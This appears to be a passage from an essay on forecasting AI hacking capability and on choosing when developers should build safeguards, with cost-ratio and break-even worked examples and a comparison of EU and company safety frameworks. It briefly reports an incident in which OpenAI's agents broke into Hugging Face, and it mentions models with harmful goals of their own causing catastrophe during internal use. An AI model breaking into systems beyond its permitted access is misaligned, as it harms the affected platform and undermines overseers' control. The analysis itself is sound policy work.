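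We can check whether a forecast could have allowed for this by converting the seven-month lead into doublings, which gives about 1.5 at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. The table uses the scatter and slope errors from the earlier example of twelve models. It also includes a 30% yearly chance of a 1.5-doubling jump, with steady growth reduced to match. In the last row, the doubling time has a 50% chance of being 4.7 months, 30% of being eight months and 20% of being three months.

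| What the forecast allows for | Chance of a lead this large, two months ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trend and scatter | 2% | 4% |
| Also a jump | 4% | 10% |
| Also doubt about the slope | 4% | 15% |

An 80% prediction interval made two months earlier would have missed Mythos Preview in every row, because the chance is below 10%. An interval made a year earlier would also have missed it if based only on trend and scatter. Allowing for a jump would have put the end of that interval almost exactly at the result, and also allowing for a change of slope would have brought the result inside it.

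The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's index doesn't measure time horizons, and nobody knew the 4.7-month rate a year earlier. A one-year forecast centred on an eight-month doubling time would have been about 2.5 doublings too low, leaving the outcome well outside most reasonable intervals. If the true lead was only three months, though, the range of even the simplest two-month forecast would have included it.

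Mythos Preview gets so much attention because it was surprising. GPT-5.5's three-month lead would have been inside the interval in every row, and most people's intervals for Cybench in 2025 contained the result.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that Mythos Preview broke the trend after accounting for its greater size and the time since earlier models. But he also calls the renewed ability to make models bigger effectively a trend break. If size explains the jump, forecasters can watch for much larger training runs and widen the upper tail of their forecasts when one is due, instead of giving every month the same chance of a jump.

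### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker needs to find a flaw before exploiting it, and the evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

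Anthropic's programme also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview and its predecessors were all very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's practical advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

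If a forecast had measured ability by the number of reported flaws, this increase in spending would have looked like a jump in AI ability. Either the question should fix the budget, or the forecast should include a separate distribution for spending.

The most recent surprise came in December 2026, when GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range AISI had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the range had no deliberately planted flaw, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". A forecaster asked when a model would first beat the range would have needed to put substantial probability on the first round of testing, just as forecasters of the virology test should have allowed for the possibility that existing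 models could already pass.

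## Setting a safety threshold from a distribution

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer has to decide what level of capability to prepare for before knowing how capable the next models will be. A forecast distribution gives the probability of each level, but the developer also has to judge how bad it would be to prepare too little or too much.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a developer builds safeguards adequate for models with a time horizon of up to *q* hours on hacking tasks, and next year's best model has a horizon of *y* hours. If *y* is above *q*, the developer loses *U* for each hour of the gap. If *y* is below *q*, it loses *O* for each hour of unnecessary preparation.

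Preparing for one more hour saves *U* if the horizon turns out to be above *q* and wastes *O* if it turns out to be below. The developer should therefore keep raising *q* as long as

*U* × P(*y* > *q*) > *O* × P(*y* < *q*)

The two sides become equal when

P(*y* < *q*) = *U* / (*U* + *O*)

If being unprepared causes 19 times as much loss per hour as being over-prepared, the right-hand side is 19/20, and the developer should prepare for the 95th percentile. The median is the right level only if both mistakes cause the same loss per hour. These losses have the same form as the pinball loss, so a forecaster's pinball loss at the 95th percentile is proportional to what this developer would lose by relying on that forecaster.

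The table applies the rule to the earlier pair of lognormal forecasts, which both have a median of 20 hours.

| Cost of being unprepared, relative to over-prepared | Quantile | Narrow forecast (log standard deviation 0.6) | Wide forecast (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 4 to 1 | 80th | 33 hours | 55 hours |
| 19 to 1 | 95th | 54 hours | 144 hours |
| 99 to 1 | 99th | 81 hours | 326 hours |

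Raising the cost ratio from 19 to 99 multiplies the level by 1.5 under the narrow forecast and by 2.3 under the wide one. Switching from the narrow forecast to the wide one at a ratio of 19 multiplies it by 2.7. A developer with a rough idea of the costs may therefore learn more by improving the estimate of the forecast's spread than by refining the ratio.

The rule also works if losses rise with each doubling instead of each hour, because the 95th percentile is the same point on either scale. It doesn't work if most of the damage begins at one particular level, which calls for a yes-or-no decision instead.

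### Act now or wait

Let *p* be the chance that models cross the threshold before the developer could otherwise be ready. Acting now costs *C* whether or not they cross it. Waiting costs nothing if they don't, and *L* if they do, where *L* is the loss that acting now would have avoided. The developer should act when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose the threshold is 100 hours and the safeguards cost $20 million. If models crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready, the expected damage would be $500 million, and the safeguards would have prevented 80% of it. *L* is then $400 million, and the break-even probability is 5%.

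The wide forecast gives a 9% chance of crossing, so building the safeguards avoids an expected $36 million in damage for $20 million. The narrow forecast gives a 0.4% chance, so the expected benefit is only about $1.5 million and the developer should wait. The break-even probability is 5% because waiting too long costs a net $380 million, 19 times the $20 million wasted by building too early.

| Loss avoided by acting | Break-even probability | Narrow forecast (0.4%) | Wide forecast (9%) |
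|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | Wait | Wait |
| $400 million | 5% | Wait | Act |
| $4 billion | 0.5% | Wait | Act |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | Act | Act |

*L* is usually the hardest number to estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that companies typically choose safeguards for a capability level without measuring the risk, so they can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

When *L* is uncertain, the developer should use its average. If *L* is equally likely to be $100 million or $2 billion, the average is $1.05 billion and the break-even is 1.9%. Averaging the break-evens for the two losses (20% and 1%) would instead give 10.5%, and the developer would wrongly wait under the wide forecast. Using the average loss assumes that the size of the loss doesn't depend on how likely a crossing is.

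Uncertainty about the tail works in a similar way. In the earlier example, three curves fitted to the same quartiles gave a 0.3%, 1.7% or 4.8% chance of a horizon above 75 hours. If the break-even chance is 5%, waiting is better under all three curves. If it is 2%, waiting is better under two curves and acting is better under the third, but the average chance with equal weight on each curve is 2.3%, so the developer should act. Counting the curves on each side would ignore how far the highest chance is above the break-even.

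### What companies and the EU require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, requires companies to estimate when they will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A single justified date is enough, because "time ranges or probability distributions" are optional.

The company documents rely more on thresholds and repeated testing. They include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Google's framework also covers Google DeepMind's models, and OpenAI's explains how the company follows the EU Code and a California law. The table compares their main provisions.

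| | Forecasting | Safety margin | Timing of tests and reports | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Timelines for each risk, with ranges or distributions optional | Required, but no size given | Full assessment before release, and usually a new report every six months for the most capable models | The margin must allow for it |
| Anthropic | No request for ranges or distributions | No numerical margin | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | A general commitment to investigate the case for risk |
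| Google | Alerts for levels a model may reach before the next assessment, with no stated probability | A "safety buffer" of no stated size | Before a new frontier model's first release, and possibly more often if progress speeds up | Tests with suitable tools and computing time |
| OpenAI | No timelines | Required, but no size given | Decision every six months on whether to update the report | Treats a single round of testing as a lower bound |

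The EU chapter comes closest to calling for a distribution when it describes the margin. The margin must account for uncertainty about later improvements in capability, the assessment, and whether attackers can get around the safeguards. One of the examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company could meet this by checking how often past results exceeded its 90th percentiles and widening its forecasts if that happened too often. But a company could also add an arbitrary 10% to its test scores and call that a margin, and the chapter gives no number that would show it was too small.

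OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company was "unable to rule out" that it had. This policy is cautious, but it leaves open how unlikely a crossing must be before OpenAI considers it ruled out. In the worked case, the cutoff would be a 5% probability.

Google's alert thresholds depend on an implicit forecast, since a model must trigger an alert before it could reach the dangerous level between assessments. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges it to be far from that level, Google may change the threshold. This is reasonable when new evidence shows the alert was too sensitive, but repeatedly raising the threshold would use up the safety margin below the dangerous level. Each change should therefore come with a new estimate of the chance that a model will reach that level before the next assessment.

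Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also involves forecasting. One way for Anthropic to meet it is to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was also about twofold, with a wide range. The two measures may use different baselines, but if they match, the chance that progress has already doubled is roughly one half. Whether to treat the threshold as crossed then depends on the consequences of being wrong, which the best estimate doesn't include.

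A company's decision also depends on what its competitors do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, on the grounds that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. Competitors with similar models and weaker safeguards reduce *L*. If they would cause half the damage anyway, *L* falls from $400 million to $200 million, and the developer in the worked case should wait even under the wide forecast. The same calculation could lead every developer to wait, even though the industry would do better if they all acted.

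### Published forecasts that comply

OpenAI's public framework contains no timelines. It summarizes a fuller document for the EU, which may contain estimates that outsiders can't score. Companies have to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the full version, but they have commercial reasons not to publish their estimates of when they will build more capable models.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a good answer could look like. It is a template with blank spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until a company exceeds its highest tier in cyber offence, and it calls for the same percentiles for every other risk. Its example of a cyber tier would also be fairly easy to check, because a model reaches it by solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. OpenAI's middle cyber tier instead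 requires "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and two evaluators could reasonably disagree about when a model provides that.

Cotra's three quantiles for time horizons have the right form for a company's forecast for the EU, but they cover the best model from any company. The company's forecast has to cover its own models and risk tiers.

### Acting on preliminary evidence

In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security before it was certain that its Astra model met the company's Critical threshold for hacking. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, as well as an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.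 With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the cost of the new monitoring at about 20% in extra computing. Suppose that came to $20 million over the period in question, and the preliminary evidence implied a 50% chance that Astra met the threshold. The monitoring would be worth its cost if it prevented more than $40 million of expected damage in the case where Astra did meet it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses. In that case, reducing the chance of such an incident by four percentage points would be enough to justify the monitoring.

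The threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting in August. The new version could state what probability of crossing the threshold triggers safeguards, which would make later decisions easier to check.

### Objections

Someone who wants more safeguards could widen the forecast to raise the chance of crossing the threshold, but if the threshold is above the median, widening can't raise that chance above 50%. We can also calculate how much widening would change a decision. With a median of 20 hours, a threshold of 100 hours and a break-even probability of 5%, the decision changes when the log standard deviation reaches about 0.98, which gives an 80% prediction interval of roughly 6 to 70 hours. People can then argue about whether that interval is reasonable. A few past outcomes aren't enough to settle small differences in width, so it helps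 if the forecaster has no stake in the decision and commits to the distribution before anyone calculates the break-even probability.

False precision is a more serious problem. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their model of cyber risk for decisions yet. They published the numbers partly so that experts could identify exactly where they disagree. Refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because a developer who waits in the worked case is acting as if the chance of crossing were below 5%. Often a developer only needs to know which side of the break-even the probability is on. In the worked case, a range of 10% to 30% would be enough, because all of it is above 5%.

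This reply fails when the possible loss is enormous. If acting costs $20 million and would avoid a $100 billion loss, the break-even probability is 0.02%. No forecasting record can distinguish a 0.01% chance from a 0.05% chance, so the developer needs another basis for the decision, such as a detailed argument for why the model can't cause the harm.

Acting on small probabilities also produces false alarms. If a developer acts whenever the chance is 9%, the model won't cross the threshold in about ten cases out of eleven. Eleven such decisions would cost $220 million and avoid a loss of about $400 million, so acting still saves money. But false alarms may also make people less willing to listen next time. If each false alarm did another $20 million of damage to the developer's credibility, the break-even probability would rise from 5% to 9.5%. A 9% chance would then fall slightly below it,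 and the developer should wait.

The extra biological safeguards that several companies adopted in 2025 may have been a false alarm, since the Active Site trial found that models gave beginners little practical help. But the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, and the companies had to decide before seeing its result. They could reduce the harm from such mistakes by acting in stages, taking less burdensome measures such as extra testing at a low probability of dangerous capabilities and delaying releases only at a higher one. Each false alarm would also be less embarrassing if they published beforehand how many they expected.

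Some decision-makers will still prefer a single number because it is easier to act on, and the cost-ratio rule gives them one. Under the wide forecast, a developer with a ratio of 19 to 1 needs to prepare for 144 hours, a company with a ratio of 4 to 1 for 55 hours, and a power grid operator with a ratio of 99 to 1 for 326 hours. Because the number depends on the ratio, a forecaster who publishes only one of these numbers has chosen a ratio for everyone else.

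### Frequent tests and fixed margins

Developers could try to avoid estimating tails by testing more often, or by always acting when a model comes within a fixed distance of the dangerous level. The size of the margin they need depends on how much capability can grow before they are ready and on how far off the measurements might be:

margin in doublings = (time between tests + time to build safeguards) / doubling time + 1.645 × spread

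If the errors follow a bell curve, the 1.645 gives a 95% chance that safeguards will be ready in time. Suppose the dangerous level is 200 hours, horizons double every 3.6 months, and safeguards take three months to build. Measurement error and the scatter between models together have a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings.

| Testing | Margin needed | Start building at a measured horizon of |
|---|---|---|
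| Every six months | 4.6 doublings | 8 hours |
| Every month | 3.2 doublings | 21 hours |
| Continuously | 3.0 doublings | 25 hours |

More frequent testing helps a lot at first, because the developer can wait longer before building. But even continuous testing still requires a margin of three doublings, more than two of which come from the spread. A fixed margin therefore contains an estimate of the tail, even if nobody has written it down.

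The margin can also become out of date. If the developer had calculated the six-monthly margin when horizons were doubling every seven months, it would have planned to start building safeguards at a horizon of about 19 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the chance of models reaching the dangerous level before the safeguards are ready rises from 5% to 24%. METR's template partly avoids this problem by calling for lighter tests at each doubling of *effective compute*, which counts both computing power and more efficient training methods, so faster development leads to more frequent tests.

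A developer can sometimes avoid forecasting by testing the finished model and keeping it private if it is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for misuse if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities and nobody steals the model. They doubt it would work for a model with harmful goals of its own, because training such a model and using it inside the company could already lead to a catastrophe.

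### A checklist for a published forecast

1. The forecast names the exact ability, the models it covers, the deadline and the organisation that will measure the result.
2. It gives low and high quantiles as well as a median, and these describe future outcomes, not the error in a current score or the spread of experts' medians.
3. It distinguishes test scores from what models can do with better tools or more attempts.
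4. It gives a probability that existing models can already do the task.
5. It allows for jumps and changes in the growth rate, and explains why each tail is as wide as it is.
6. It gives the chance of crossing the threshold over a period long enough to include the next test and the time needed to build safeguards.
7. The forecaster has published results for all earlier questions, with misses above and below the ranges counted separately.
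8. Anyone who recommends action based on the forecast states the costs they assumed and how much the tail would have to change to reverse the decision.
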